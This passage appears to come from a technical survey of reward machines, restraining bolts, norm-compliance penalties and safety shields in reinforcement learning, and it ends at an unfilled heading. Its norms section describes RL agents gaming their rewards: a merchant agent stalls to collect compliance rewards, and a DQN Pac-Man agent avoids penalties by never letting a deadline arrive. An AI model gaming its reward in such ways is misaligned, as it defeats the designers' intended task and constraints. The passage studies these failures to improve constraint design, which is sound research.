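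The permissive machine was also the slowest to train on, most noticeably in the gold-or-gem task. A machine that allows more plans has more states, and the agent has to learn what to do in each. The number of plans can grow exponentially with the number of high-level actions, so for large tasks a designer may have to include only some of them. In the 60-step example, full flexibility led to a solution three steps shorter than the next best plan. That improvement may not justify slower training if the designer already knows a decent plan and has little training time.

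### Several objectives at once

A designer may also want the agent to do several things that compete for its time, without deciding in advance how much each is worth. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (2026) runs a machine for each task, and its policy takes the states of all the machines as input. But the policy trains on one overall reward, which fixes the trade-off between the tasks before training starts.

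*Leveraging Reward Machines for Efficient Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Aronis, Dastani and colleagues, 2026) keeps the rewards for different objectives separate. Its multi-objective reward machine runs one reward machine per objective and outputs a list of their rewards. The learner then looks for the Pareto set, which contains each policy for which no other policy does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. The user can choose among these policies later.

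Each state of the combined machine is a combination of the individual machines' states, so every added objective multiplies the number of states. But some combinations can never occur. For example, if one machine enters a state only when the agent presses button A, and another enters a state only when the agent presses button B, the two machines cannot enter those states at the same step. Building the combined machine outwards from its initial state leaves out impossible combinations, which in the tests reduced 16 states to 10, 12 to 8 and 9 to 5.

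The test environment was a grid of 25 cells with two buttons. One objective rewarded pressing A, B, B in that order, and the other rewarded B, A, A. Aronis and colleagues trained a multi-objective form of Q-learning, with and without CRM, for 50,000 steps and 30 random seeds. The most informative test rewarded the first sequence only once and the second every time. The agent can complete the repeatable sequence any number of times before turning to the other, and each number gives a different balance between the two objectives. The learner found the whole range of these policies with CRM, but only a couple without it. Without CRM, it found a policy early in training that completed the one-off sequence, and as its estimates for that policy kept improving, the alternatives always seemed worse on both objectives.

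The result was less clear-cut when both sequences could repeat. CRM again recovered the full set of trade-offs, including the extremes that ignore one objective. But Aronis and colleagues cut off evaluation episodes after 200 steps, too early for the differences between many of CRM's policies to appear. CRM scored better than the plain learner on expected utility but worse on the other two quality measures. It also took longer to run, 7.5 minutes against 3 in this test. CRM extends to several objectives without any change of principle, because relabelling a step works the same way whether the machine outputs one number or five. According to Aronis and colleagues, HRM and automated shaping do not extend as naturally. Both use a single value for each machine state or edge, and with competing objectives that value does not exist until someone decides how to weigh the objectives.

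## Restraining bolts: rewards and progress signals from an outside authority

An agent can fully use a reward machine only if it can detect the events the machine uses and the designer shares the machine with it. Either condition may fail when one party builds the agent and another wants to impose a rule on it. The rule may depend on facts that the agent's sensors do not detect, and whoever writes the rule may not know how the agent represents its surroundings.

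De Giacomo and colleagues proposed the restraining bolt for this situation in 2019. The name comes from Star Wars, where owners attach restraining bolts to droids to limit what they can do. The reinforcement learning version gives the agent extra rewards and a signal showing how far it has got. It is weaker than the fictional version because it does not block any action.

### Two descriptions of one party

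One example is a robot that serves drinks and snacks at a party. Its state consists of its position and orientation and the locations of the items and people. It earns a reward for each delivery, so by itself it learns to carry any item to any person by the shortest path. It cannot recognise individual people or remember who has received what. The host wants every guest to get exactly one drink and one snack, and no minor to get alcohol. This rule depends on each guest's identity, age and items received, none of which is in the robot's state.

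The agent and the authority therefore have separate descriptions of the same world. At each step, the agent's sensors produce its state s, and the authority's sensors produce a set ℓ of events that are true, such as "the guest at this table is an adult". Nobody writes down how s and ℓ are related. A traditional approach in artificial intelligence would require axioms connecting the two, which *Restraining bolts for Reinforcement Learning agents* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2020) calls "glue". Reinforcement learning does not need these axioms, because the world or a simulator produces both s and ℓ after every action, and the agent learns from the consequences.

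Keeping the descriptions separate can make the agent much simpler. In the video game Breakout, a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. *Reinforcement Learning for LTLf/LDLf Goals* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018) considers an agent that controls the paddle and observes the paddle's position and the ball's position and direction, but not the bricks. Suppose the rule is to clear the columns of bricks from left to right. Adding 24 bricks to the agent's state, each present or removed, would multiply the number of states by up to 2²⁴, about 17 million. An automaton for the rule needs only one state for each number of columns cleared so far, plus one for failure. The authority can also reuse a bolt on another agent or replace an agent's bolt with a different one.

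### What the bolt sends

A restraining bolt is a set of pairs (φ₁, r₁), …, (φₘ, rₘ), where φᵢ is a formula over the authority's events and rᵢ is the reward for satisfying it. The formulas can be written in LTLf or in LDLf, which extends LTLf with regular expressions. Each formula has an automaton with states Qᵢ and accepting states Fᵢ ⊆ Qᵢ. At every step, the bolt reads the current events ℓ, advances the automata and sends the agent a reward and a progress signal.

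- **Extra reward.** The bolt adds up rᵢ for every automaton that is now in an accepting state. If R(s, a, s′) is the reward the agent would receive anyway, its total reward is R(s, a, s′) + Σ rᵢ, with the sum over all i for which qᵢ′ is in Fᵢ.
- **The automaton states.** The agent receives q = (q₁, …, qₘ), encoded for example as a single integer.

To use a bolt, the agent needs one extra variable in its state, but its learning algorithm can stay the same. The 2018 version also gives the agent a stop action that ends the episode, and the bolt adds its rewards only then. This prevents the agent from collecting the same reward repeatedly by waiting in an accepting state.

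As in the three-cell corridor, the extra reward is not enough without the automaton states. Suppose the party has one guest, the counter always has both drinks and snacks, and the robot makes two trips before the episode ends. The bolt gives a reward of 1 if the guest ends up with one of each. At the counter, the robot's own state is the same before both trips, so without q its best policy is to choose at random, which succeeds half the time. Raising the reward to 100 would not change that. With q as an input, the robot can take a drink first and a snack second, and so follow the rule every time.

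Each added formula can multiply the number of combined states, as with multi-objective reward machines. *Temporal Logic Monitoring Rewards via Transducers* (De Giacomo, Favorito and colleagues, 2020) merges the automata into a single machine that outputs the rewards, which sometimes saves an exponential number of states.

### How a bolt differs from a reward machine

A restraining bolt and a reward machine may use the same automaton, but they give the learner different information. *Learning Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues, 2021) defines a reward machine over features that the agent can detect. A bolt's sensors belong to the authority, and the agent receives neither their readings nor the automaton's transition table.

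An agent with a bolt therefore cannot use counterfactual experiences (CRM), which require both. The authority could compute these experiences and send them to the agent, but hidden facts can make them misleading. Toro Icarte and colleagues illustrate this kind of problem with an agent that observes only the room it is in. Pressing a button makes a cookie appear at random in a green or blue room. If the agent then enters the green room, it may find nothing. This can happen when the machine's state means "the cookie is in the blue room", but not when it means "the cookie is in the green room". Using this experience to update both states gives a wrong estimate for the second.

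A reward machine also normally defines the agent's whole task, whereas a restraining bolt adds to a task the agent already has. The party robot still receives its original reward for every delivery, so the bolt's rewards must be large enough to make following the rule worthwhile.

### The reduction theorem

De Giacomo and colleagues' main theorem is that the agent can solve this problem with ordinary reinforcement learning on the pairs (q, s). They define a solution as a policy that maximises the expected return and may depend on the whole history of automaton states and agent states. According to the theorem, the pairs form an MDP, and a policy optimal for that MDP is also optimal for the original problem. An agent that receives q would therefore need no further memory.

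De Giacomo and colleagues reach this conclusion in four steps:

1. They assume that the agent's state and the events are Markovian when taken together. The probability of the next s′ and ℓ′ depends only on the current s, ℓ and action a. Anything else that affects the future would have to be in s or ℓ.
2. They add the automata. The states are now triples (q, s, ℓ), and q′ follows from q and ℓ′. This is the usual product MDP.
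3. They consider only policies that ignore ℓ, because the agent cannot observe it. They acknowledge that this may exclude policies with a higher return, and accept the loss in order to leave the agent's sensors alone.
4. They remove ℓ from the state. Since q′ can be computed from q and ℓ′, they argue, the current ℓ is unnecessary, and one can average the transition probabilities over ℓ′. They conclude that the value of a policy that ignores ℓ is the same for any two sets of events: v(q, s, ℓ₁) = v(q, s, ℓ₂).

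The last step does not follow, because the probability of each ℓ′ depends on ℓ, even though computing q′ from a given ℓ′ does not require ℓ. For example, a guest who is a minor at this step will also be a minor at the next.

For example, suppose a guest is an adult or a minor with probability ½ each. The robot, already at the guest's table, serves either wine or juice, and the episode ends. The bolt gives a reward of r for serving wine to an adult or juice to a minor, but neither s nor q shows the guest's age. A policy that always serves wine has a value of r if the guest is an adult and 0 if the guest is a minor, whereas the proof requires these values to be equal. Averaged over the two kinds of guest, serving either drink has an expected reward of r/2. A policy with access to the guest's age would get r.

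This example refutes the proof but not the theorem, which only compares policies that use automaton and agent states. Every such policy earns r/2 here. A modified example refutes the theorem too. The robot first meets each guest at the door, and adults wear a wristband that its camera detects there but not at the table, where the guest's hands are out of view. A policy with memory can earn r by serving wine to the guests who wore a wristband and juice to the others. A policy that uses only the current pair (q, s) still earns r/2, because the pair at the table is the same for every guest. All the assumptions hold, including the first, but the pairs do not form an MDP.

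De Giacomo and colleagues do not raise this objection. Their 2020 summary repeats the theorem unchanged and adds that the agent can still find an optimal solution when it looks only for policies based on the current pair. The objection applies even more strongly to a 2024 paper by De Giacomo, Favorito and Patrizi. *Regular Clocks for Temporal Task Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* defines the problem so that a policy may depend on the history of both the agent's features and the authority's events, then uses the 2019 argument to drop the events from the state. Under this definition, the example without wristbands is already a counterexample to the theorem, since the best policy earns r and the best policy based only on the current pair earns r/2.

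### An assumption that repairs the theorem

The 2019 theorem becomes true with one more assumption, which resembles Malegaonkar and colleagues' condition for partly hidden environments:

Pr(q′, s′ | q, s, a, earlier history) = Pr(q′, s′ | q, s, a)

The total reward depends only on s, a, s′ and q′, so under this assumption the pairs form an MDP, and memory cannot improve on the best policy for it. The wristbands violate the assumption because they predict how q will change when the robot serves wine. The 2024 version needs a stronger assumption, that Pr(q′, s′ | q, s, ℓ, a) is the same for every ℓ that can occur with q and s. Access to the hidden facts would then not improve the best policy. *Automata-Theoretic Techniques for Reasoning and Learning in Linear-Time Temporal Logics* (Favorito, 2022) restates the claim that the agent can learn to conform "under general circumstances", which have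 to include an assumption of this kind.

Toro Icarte and colleagues use a similar condition for a different purpose. They search for a reward machine that can serve as the agent's memory when part of the environment is hidden. They show three machines for the cookie problem, all of which give a reward of 1 for eating a cookie and 0 otherwise. The simplest predicts every reward correctly but is inadequate as a memory because it stores nothing useful. The most detailed has four states: no cookie, a cookie in an unknown room, a cookie in the green room and a cookie in the blue room. Together, the current observation and the state of this machine make the problem Markovian.

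The same is true of a bolt, so the way the authority writes a formula can affect what the agent is able to learn. Let a mean that the guest is an adult, w that the robot serves wine, and j that it serves juice. Here are two ways to write the drinks rule:

- F ((a ∧ w) ∨ (¬a ∧ j))
- (a ∧ F w) ∨ (¬a ∧ F j)

A guest's age does not change during an episode, so both formulas reward the same episodes, but their automata differ. With the automaton for F ((a ∧ w) ∨ (¬a ∧ j)), which stays in its initial state until the robot serves the right drink, the robot earns r/2. The automaton for (a ∧ F w) ∨ (¬a ∧ F j) reads the guest's age at the first step. If the guest is an adult, it moves to a state where F w remains to be satisfied, and if not, it moves to one where F j remains. If the robot needs at least one step to reach the table, it receives this state before it has to choose a drink, so it can learn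 to serve wine in the first state and juice in the second, and earn r.

The second formula works because q now reveals the guest's age. No policy can follow this rule reliably without some indication of age, so an authority that wants to keep ages private from the robot's owner would have to accept the lower return.

### Breakout, Sapientino and the cocktail party

De Giacomo and colleagues tested bolts on several small problems using n-step Sarsa, a relative of Q-learning. Sarsa corrects each table entry towards the value of the action the agent takes next, instead of the best available action. The n-step version adds up the next n rewards before it relies on another table entry. They set n = 100 and γ = 0.999, and had the agent explore with probability 0.2. Their code was unoptimised, single-threaded Python.

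They also shaped the rewards. An automaton state has a higher potential when fewer transitions separate it from the nearest accepting state, so each transition towards acceptance brings a positive reward. As with reward machines, this preserves the optimal policy if every episode ends with the same potential. Their method can also build the automaton during training and recompute the potentials as new states appear, so the authority does not have to build a large automaton in advance.

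Sapientino, one of the test problems, is an educational game for children aged five to eight, in which a small robot visits coloured cells on a 5-by-7 grid and beeps to mark each visit. There are seven colours, with three cells each. De Giacomo and colleagues' rules required the robot to visit either two or all three cells of each colour, taking the colours in a fixed order. The robot's state contained its position and, where relevant, the direction it was facing. Only the bolt received the colour of the current cell and whether the robot had just beeped.

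In the cocktail party, the robot had two kinds of drinks and snacks to serve to two guests. It trained in a simulator based on RoboCup@Home, a competition for household robots. De Giacomo and colleagues suggest that a physical version of the bolt could get the guests' ages and identities from a commercial face-recognition service.

| Problem | Rule | Agent's abilities | Training time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
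| Breakout, 24 bricks | clear columns from left to right | move and fire | 5 min | goal reached |
| Breakout, 20 bricks | clear columns from left to right | move only | 1 h | goal reached |
| Sapientino | two cells of each colour, in order | move in four directions | 3 min | 14 of 14 cells |
| Sapientino | three cells of each colour, in order | drive and turn | 1 h | 21 of 21 cells |
| Cocktail party | one drink and one snack per guest, no alcohol for minors | move, grasp and deliver | about 1 min | 4 of 4 deliveries |

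The same Breakout bolt worked for a paddle that can only bounce the ball and one that can fire bullets at the bricks, although the two need very different policies. The Sapientino agent could also learn ten tasks in a Minecraft-like grid with new actions and a new bolt, but the same state representation and learning algorithm. Learning took 5 minutes if the agent moved in four directions and 15 if it had to turn.

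These results provide little evidence about how reliably training succeeds, because De Giacomo and colleagues chose the time limit for each problem so that the agent would always find a policy that achieved the goal. They do not claim that the policies were optimal.

The experiments also differ in whether they satisfy the assumption that repairs the theorem. Sapientino does, because a cell's colour depends only on its position and the robot's action determines whether it beeps, so the pair (q, s) includes everything that matters. At the cocktail party, the guests sat at fixed, known positions. If each seat always had the same guest, the robot could learn which table should get juice without information about age. But if the guests changed seats after training, the same policy could bring wine to the minor. The experiment therefore does not test whether a robot can follow the rule with new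 guests.

Breakout violates the assumption. The ball bounces if it hits a brick and continues if the brick is gone, but neither the paddle's state nor the number of cleared columns shows which bricks remain, so earlier observations of the ball would help predict its path. The agent still learned to clear the columns in order. This shows that an agent can learn a useful policy without the assumption, although the theorem needs it to guarantee that the policy is optimal. Using n = 100 may have helped, because the agent relied less on table entries that average over different arrangements of bricks.

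Even with shaping, the bolt's main reward arrives only when the agent satisfies a formula. Later methods give more detailed feedback. In *Temporal Logic Monitoring Rewards via Transducers*, De Giacomo and colleagues base rewards on the four verdicts used in runtime monitoring, which show whether a formula is currently true or false and whether that can still change. A bolt could then subtract a reward as soon as a violation becomes irreversible. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) replaces true and false with a quantitative version of LTLf, which lets its monitor reward partial progress throughout an episode. WhiteMech's *Transfer Learning over Heterogeneous Agents with Restraining Bolts* instead uses the fact that the bolt and the agent have separate sensors. It records only the bolt's events during play in a simplified game, and labels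 each trace as good or bad according to the formula. Because the traces omit the player's own sensor readings, they can also serve as a standard for an agent with different sensors.

### What a bolt does not guarantee

A restraining bolt does not guarantee that the agent will comply during training. Nor does it guarantee compliance afterwards, as methods that block unsafe actions do. De Giacomo and colleagues acknowledge that the authority can write any formula over any events, including one that the agent cannot satisfy.

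An agent can learn to comply with a restraining bolt without a model of how its actions affect the bolt's events. According to De Giacomo and colleagues, an authority that wants proof of compliance must supply that model, which connects s to ℓ. The authority can then apply model checking, an automated method for verifying that a system satisfies a formula, to the learned policy. For the party robot, the authority would have to specify where guests of each age may sit and whether they can move.

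The training procedure also gave the agent no practice in what to do after a violation, because episodes ended as soon as an automaton reached a state from which the agent could no longer satisfy the formula. If the robot served wine to a minor at a real party, the party would continue, and the robot would have to act with q at a value from which it had never acted in training.

### A clock for the authority

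The original bolt reads its events at every step the agent takes, which can be inconvenient when the rule concerns a slower process. The party robot may take dozens of steps between deliveries, but a rule such as "the second delivery must be a snack" concerns only the deliveries. In their 2024 paper, De Giacomo and colleagues add a clock that selects which steps reach the automaton used to determine the rewards.

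The clock is a function that takes the trace so far and returns 1 for a tick or 0 for no tick. A finite automaton must be able to compute it. If the clock ticks, the bolt passes the current events on; otherwise it ignores them and adds no reward. Let v mean that the robot makes a delivery and k that the item is a snack. With a clock that ticks whenever v is true, the trace ∅, {v}, ∅, ∅, {v, k} becomes {v}, {v, k}. The rule about the second delivery is then simply X k. Without the clock, the authority would have to describe the waiting as well:

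¬v U (v ∧ X (¬v U (v ∧ k)))

To train an agent with such a rule, De Giacomo and colleagues combine the clock's automaton and the reward machine into one machine, whose states are pairs of a clock state and a reward-machine state. The clock state advances at every step, but the reward-machine state advances only at a tick. The number of combined states is at most the product of the two machines' sizes, so a two-state clock at most doubles the size of the reward machine. De Giacomo and colleagues prove that the combined machine gives the same rewards as the separate clock and rule, but the paper contains no experiments.

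A clock does not let an authority express any new rules, because every clocked LDLf or LTLf specification has an equivalent without a clock. But the translations that De Giacomo and colleagues describe involve three successive exponential increases in size for LDLf and four for LTLf. Combining the automata avoids this translation, so the authority can keep the short formula.

The agent still needs a progress signal at every step, even if the rewards follow a slower clock. Suppose the clock ticks every second step and the bolt gives a reward of 1 for handing over a drink at a tick. A robot that reaches the guest on odd and even steps equally often will succeed half the time if it serves immediately. If it receives the clock's state as part of q, it can wait one step when necessary and succeed every time.

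## Norms: why rewarding compliance can backfire

A restraining bolt rewards an agent for satisfying a formula. In *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024) applied the technique to social, ethical and legal norms, and found that it could make an agent go round in cycles instead of finishing its task. The agent prolonged the episode to collect more rewards for compliance.

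### How norms differ from constraints

A norm describes ideal behaviour that people expect agents to fall short of sometimes, whereas a constraint describes behaviour that a designer wants to rule out. A norm may apply only in certain circumstances or have exceptions, and breaking it may trigger a further duty, called a contrary-to-duty obligation. For example, a driver should not hit a parked car, but one who does should leave a name and phone number. In *Deontic Logic*, Broersen, Gabbay and colleagues treat contrary-to-duty obligations as one of the fundamental problems in the logic of obligation and permission.

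Neufeld and colleagues write O(α | β) for "α is obligatory when β is true". A prohibition is an obligation not to do something, and the only permissions they consider are exceptions to obligations. No LTLf formula can express that something is obligatory, but a formula can describe the traces in which the agent complies, using two more symbols. β → α means "if β, then α", and is true whenever β is false. φ R ψ ("release") means that ψ stays true up to and including the step when φ first becomes true, or to the end of the trace if φ never does.

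| Obligation | Compliance | Violation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punctual: α whenever β | G (β → α) | F (β ∧ ¬α) | at a tree, do not take wood |
| Maintenance: after β, keep α true until δ | G (β → (δ R α)) | F (β ∧ (¬δ U ¬α)) | after picking up coffee, keep the cup level until delivery |
| Achievement: after β, make α true before δ | G (β → (α R ¬δ)) | F (β ∧ (¬α U δ)) | after leaving home, reach the market before sunset |

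An agent satisfies all three compliance formulas if β never happens. It also satisfies the achievement formula if the deadline δ never arrives, even if it has done nothing.

Contrary-to-duty obligations cause a different problem. Suppose a merchant should stay out of dangerous areas, but should hand over its goods if bandits attack it in one. Joining the two compliance formulas with "and" gives

G ¬danger ∧ G ((danger ∧ attack) → unload)

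Once the merchant enters a dangerous area, this formula is false whatever the merchant does next, so it gives the merchant no reason to hand over its goods. If the merchant never enters one, the second half of the formula is automatically true. The second duty therefore has no effect. Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni had pointed this out in *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning*.

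### A merchant that gains by stalling

The merchant is the agent in a small grid game, where it gathers wood and ore and sells them at a market. When bandits attack, it can fight, hand over its goods or try to escape. Fighting and handing over the goods both end the attack, but Neufeld and colleagues made escape attempts always fail.

Their worked example has one dangerous area, one tree and one rock. The merchant earns 50 points for extracting a resource and 100 for unloading it at the market. A bolt gives it an extra reward r at every step at which it satisfies G (tree → ¬extract), the rule against taking wood. It therefore earns r even when it is nowhere near a tree. Neufeld and colleagues compare three policies, starting in the dangerous area:

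- The merchant obeys. It fights, takes only the ore and sells it, for a return of 50γ² + 100γ¹⁰ + r(1 + γ + … + γ⁹).
- It disobeys by taking the wood as well. This adds 50γ⁴ + 100γ¹⁰ and, in their calculation, costs rγ⁴.
- It gives up on the task and tries to escape 15 times, until it reaches the maximum damage and loses 50 points. The return is r(1 + γ + … + γ¹⁴) − 50γ¹⁵.

Obeying is better than disobeying if r > 50 + 100γ⁶, which is 103.14 for γ = 0.9. Obeying is better than giving up if r < 59.99, so no value of r meets both conditions.

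The first bound depends on how long the merchant goes without the reward after taking the wood. The calculation subtracts r for one step only, as if the automaton recovered immediately. But an automaton for an "always" formula stays in its dead state after a violation. Neufeld and colleagues do reset automata, but they introduce the reset later, for bolts that penalise violations, and their definition of the rewarding bolt has none. Under that definition, the disobedient merchant loses r at each of the six remaining steps, and the first bound becomes

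r > (50 + 100γ⁶) / (1 + γ + … + γ⁵) ≈ 22.0

With r between 22 and 60, obeying would then be the best of the three policies.

However, the merchant can also stall for a while and then finish the task. If a policy has a return of V, waiting one step before starting it gives r + γV, which is larger than V whenever V < r/(1 − γ). For the obedient policy, this is the case once r exceeds 21.6. A reward large enough to prevent the theft is therefore already large enough to make stalling worthwhile. The returns for r = 30 show the effect:

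| Policy | Violation costs one step's reward | Violation costs all later rewards |
|---|---|---|
| obey and finish | 270.8 | 270.8 |
| take the wood and finish | 318.8 | 246.2 |
| give up | 227.9 | 227.9 |
| try to escape 14 times, then obey and finish | 293.3 | 293.3 |

If the merchant can observe how much damage it has taken, as the delayed policy requires, no r makes prompt obedience optimal on this map under either reading. Under the second reading, the two bounds, 21.6 and 22.0, are so close that a workable reward could exist on a slightly different map, but the designer would still have to find it without knowing the map.

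### Penalties for violations

As a remedy, Neufeld and colleagues propose the normative restraining bolt, which gives no reward for compliance and subtracts a penalty r when the agent satisfies a violation formula. They take the idea from the logician Alan Ross Anderson, who in 1958 analysed an obligation as something whose omission necessarily leads to a sanction.

In the worked example, the obedient policy is now worth 50γ² + 100γ¹⁰, about 75.4. Delaying it by one step lowers its value to 67.8, and giving up is worth about −10.3. Any penalty above 103.14, however large, makes the obedient policy the best one.

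The new bolt needs a reset because a violation formula starts with "eventually", so it stays true once the agent has satisfied it. Without a reset, the bolt would penalize the agent at every later step whatever the agent did, so the agent would have no reason to avoid a second violation. When the agent breaks a punctual or achievement obligation, the automaton returns to its initial state. When the agent breaks a maintenance obligation, the automaton returns to its state just before the violation, so the bolt penalizes the agent again for each further step in violation. To allow an exception, the designer adds a formula for the permitted case with a reward of +r, which cancels the penalty.

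Neufeld and colleagues tested this on a larger map, training the merchant with Q-learning for 5,000 episodes per set of norms. Without norms, the merchant took the route with the most resources and fought the bandits.

| Norms | Penalty | Learned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| stay out of dangerous areas; if attacked in one, hand over the goods | 5 for entering, 120 for keeping the goods | hands over its goods in the first area, which it has to cross, and avoids the second |
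| take no wood, except when carrying none | 100, cancelled by the exception | takes wood once |
| reach the market before sunset | 50 | takes a shorter, less profitable route |

The contrary-to-duty obligation now affects the merchant's behaviour because it has its own penalty. The merchant loses 5 for entering the first area whatever it does there, but can still avoid losing 120 by giving up its goods. These results show that the bolt can produce the intended behaviour, but they cover one route per set of norms, and Neufeld and colleagues chose the penalties by trial and error.

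### Computing the penalties

An earlier method, in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022), also penalised violations and treated compliance as a separate objective. To detect violations, it ran a theorem prover each time the agent reached a new state during training. *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2025) keeps the automata, which need less computation, but gives every norm its own objective, as in multi-objective reinforcement learning. The designer ranks the norms, and an algorithm computes the penalties.

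The algorithm first finds the policies that are optimal for some combination of penalties. Among these, it picks the policy with the lowest expected discounted number of violations of the top norm. It breaks ties by the second norm, and so on, with the agent's own task last. Linear programming then finds the smallest penalties that make this policy optimal. Neufeld and colleagues prove that if training with these penalties reaches an optimal policy, that policy respects the ranking of the norms.

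In one test, the merchant's top norm was to reach the market before sunset, and its second was to avoid dangerous areas. The only way to the market led through a dangerous area. With the danger norm alone, the merchant circled near its home until the episode ended. Penalties can therefore also make an agent stall when its task requires a violation. With both norms, the merchant crossed the unavoidable area, avoided a second one and arrived on time. The computed penalties were 15.5 for missing the sunset deadline and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area. The higher-ranked norm probably needed the smaller penalty because the merchant already earned points for reaching the market.

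The same method found penalties of 2.9 and 67.7 for the norms about danger and handing over goods, compared with the earlier hand-picked values of 5 and 120. However, the computation for the sunset example took about two and a half hours on one processor core and needed up to 256 GB of memory. The number of policies to consider can also grow exponentially with the number of states.

Because each norm has its own table of values, a designer can also suspend a norm without retraining by setting its weight to zero. In a test, a permission to take wood came into force after 15 steps. The merchant left the first tree alone, took wood from the second, and then took no more. The resulting policy is not always the best one for the new norms, though, because the other tables still predict what happens if the agent follows its old policy from the next step on.

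### Ranked norms in Pac-Man

A strict ranking can make an agent useless when every useful action carries some risk. *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car whose top norm is to avoid collisions. If the garage is perfectly safe, the car will never leave it, however small the risk on the road. *Built to Behave* (Tulcan, 2026) relaxes compliance in another way, with a restraining bolt that permits a violation when the values behind the norms justify it.

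Neufeld and colleagues' 2026 method searches for penalties by training agents with many different combinations and scoring the results. The score is the average game score as a fraction of the maximum, plus a term for each norm:

b^w × (share of possible violations that the agent avoided)

Here w is the norm's rank, with higher numbers for more important norms, and several norms can share a rank. A very large b makes the ranking strict. With a moderate b, such as the 10 used in the search, a large improvement on a minor norm can outweigh a small decline on a major one. When Neufeld and colleagues compared values of b for one set of norms, raising b slightly improved compliance with the top norm but greatly reduced compliance with the one below it.

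The test was a small Pac-Man maze with two ghosts, which the agent can eat for 200 points each after swallowing a power pellet. One norm forbade eating ghosts. A second, ranked higher, required the agent to eat one before its score reached 100. The best compromise is to eat exactly one ghost, early. A contrary-to-duty norm required the agent to stop for one turn after eating a ghost. Neufeld and colleagues trained agents with two neural-network methods: DQN, a version of Q-learning, and PPO, which adjusts the policy's action probabilities directly. The results below are averages over 20 trained policies, each tested for 10,000 games:

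| Norms | Method | Games with missed deadline | Ghosts eaten per game | Missed stops per game | Games won | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | DQN | 65% | 3.71 | 3.43 | 84% | 1,490 |
| none | PPO | 73% | 3.64 | 3.39 | 85% | 1,498 |
| eat no ghosts | DQN | – | 0.009 | – | 93% | 869 |
| eat no ghosts | PPO | – | 0.005 | – | 89% | 839 |
| eat no ghosts, but one before 100 points | DQN | 41% | 0.09 | – | 18% | 44 |
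| eat no ghosts, but one before 100 points | PPO | 4% | 1.03 | – | 82% | 909 |
| both, and stop after eating | DQN | 12% | 0.86 | 0 | 77% | 856 |
| both, and stop after eating | PPO | 3% | 1.10 | 0.003 | 90% | 1,030 |

The agents that avoided ghosts scored much lower than agents without norms, but the difference was smaller than the roughly 740 points that agents without norms earned from ghosts. PPO also found the intended compromise between the conflicting norms and almost always stopped after eating.

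DQN, using penalties that the search had chosen for PPO, failed on the conflict. It missed the deadline in 41 per cent of games and ate a ghost in at most 9 per cent. In at least half of its games it did neither, so its score must never have reached 100 in those games. The averages are not enough to tell whether it idled or lost early. Either way, it avoided both penalties because the deadline never arrived. A designer could prevent this by adding a deadline in time steps, or by treating an unmet obligation at the end of the game as a violation.

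Neufeld and colleagues also compared their agents with two methods that plan with an abstract model of the game. On the simple ban, those methods averaged 0.06 and 0.19 violations per game, against less than 0.01 for the bolts. The results were closer when the norms allowed the agent to eat the blue ghost. The better planning method averaged 0.03 violations and a score of 1,139. With a bolt, PPO averaged 0.02 violations and a score of 963, while DQN averaged 0.05 violations and a score of 1,214. The bolts required more training experience but no model of the game.

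When DQN learned from screen images instead of a list of game features, it still learned the simple ban, but training failed on the sets with conflicting norms. Neufeld and colleagues attribute this to the timing of the penalties, since the agent is penalized immediately for eating a ghost but is penalized for passing one up only later, when it misses the deadline.

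## Constraints that block actions or limit cost

An agent that learns from penalties has to commit violations first, which does no harm in Pac-Man but means broken vases when a robot learns among real ones. A designer can instead block dangerous actions from the first step of training, or leave every action available and limit the average harm. In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2024) count these two approaches and reward shaping as the main categories of safe reinforcement learning.

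### How to compute a shield

A shield is a filter that removes or replaces actions that would break a safety specification. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) computes the shield from two automata before training.

- The safety automaton represents the rule. It reads the labels and the agent's actions, and a trace obeys the rule as long as the automaton stays in its safe states. For G ¬d, it needs one safe state and one error state. A rule against staying on a bomb for more than two steps in a row needs more states, because the automaton has to count.
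- The abstraction represents the environment. It records which labels can follow which actions, without probabilities and without anything irrelevant to safety. It may include events that never happen, but it must not leave out any that can.

Together, the two automata define a game whose positions are pairs of states, one from each automaton. The agent chooses actions, the environment chooses among the outcomes that the abstraction allows, and the agent loses if the safety automaton reaches its error state. The winning region W is the set of positions from which the agent can ensure that it never loses, whatever the environment does.

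An algorithm finds W by working backwards. It starts with the error positions and marks them as dangerous. It then marks every position where each of the agent's actions has at least one possible outcome that is already dangerous, and repeats this until nothing changes. The unmarked positions form W. At position g, the shield allows

{a : every position that can follow g and a is in W}

Suppose four cells lie in a row, numbered from west to east. There is a decoration in cell 4, and the agent is next to it in cell 3. It can move east or west, and moving west from cell 1 leaves it in place. The shield depends on the floor:

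| Floor | Dangerous cells | Blocked moves |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 4 | east from 3 |
| cell 3 is so steep that any move from it ends in cell 4 | 3, 4 | east from 2 |
| as above, and a move east from cell 1 sometimes carries the agent two cells | 3, 4 | east from 1 and 2 |

On the steep floor, the shield blocks moving east from cell 2. That move breaks nothing by itself, but no later move could keep the decoration from breaking.

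Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a water tank that must neither run dry nor reach 100 litres. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in per second when the valve is open, and up to 1 litre per second flows out whether the valve is open or closed. After each change, the valve must keep its setting for three seconds. The shield therefore stops the agent from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because at 94 litres, three seconds of full inflow without any outflow would fill the tank. The method derives this limit automatically from a game with 602 positions, and computing the shield took less than a second.

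The shield's guarantee holds only while the tank behaves as the abstraction allows. If it does anything else, the game moves to what Alshiekh and colleagues call a paradise state, which counts as a win whatever happens next, so the shield allows every action from then on. Koenighofer and colleagues recommend a fallback, such as braking or landing, for unforeseen situations.

### Filtering before or after the choice

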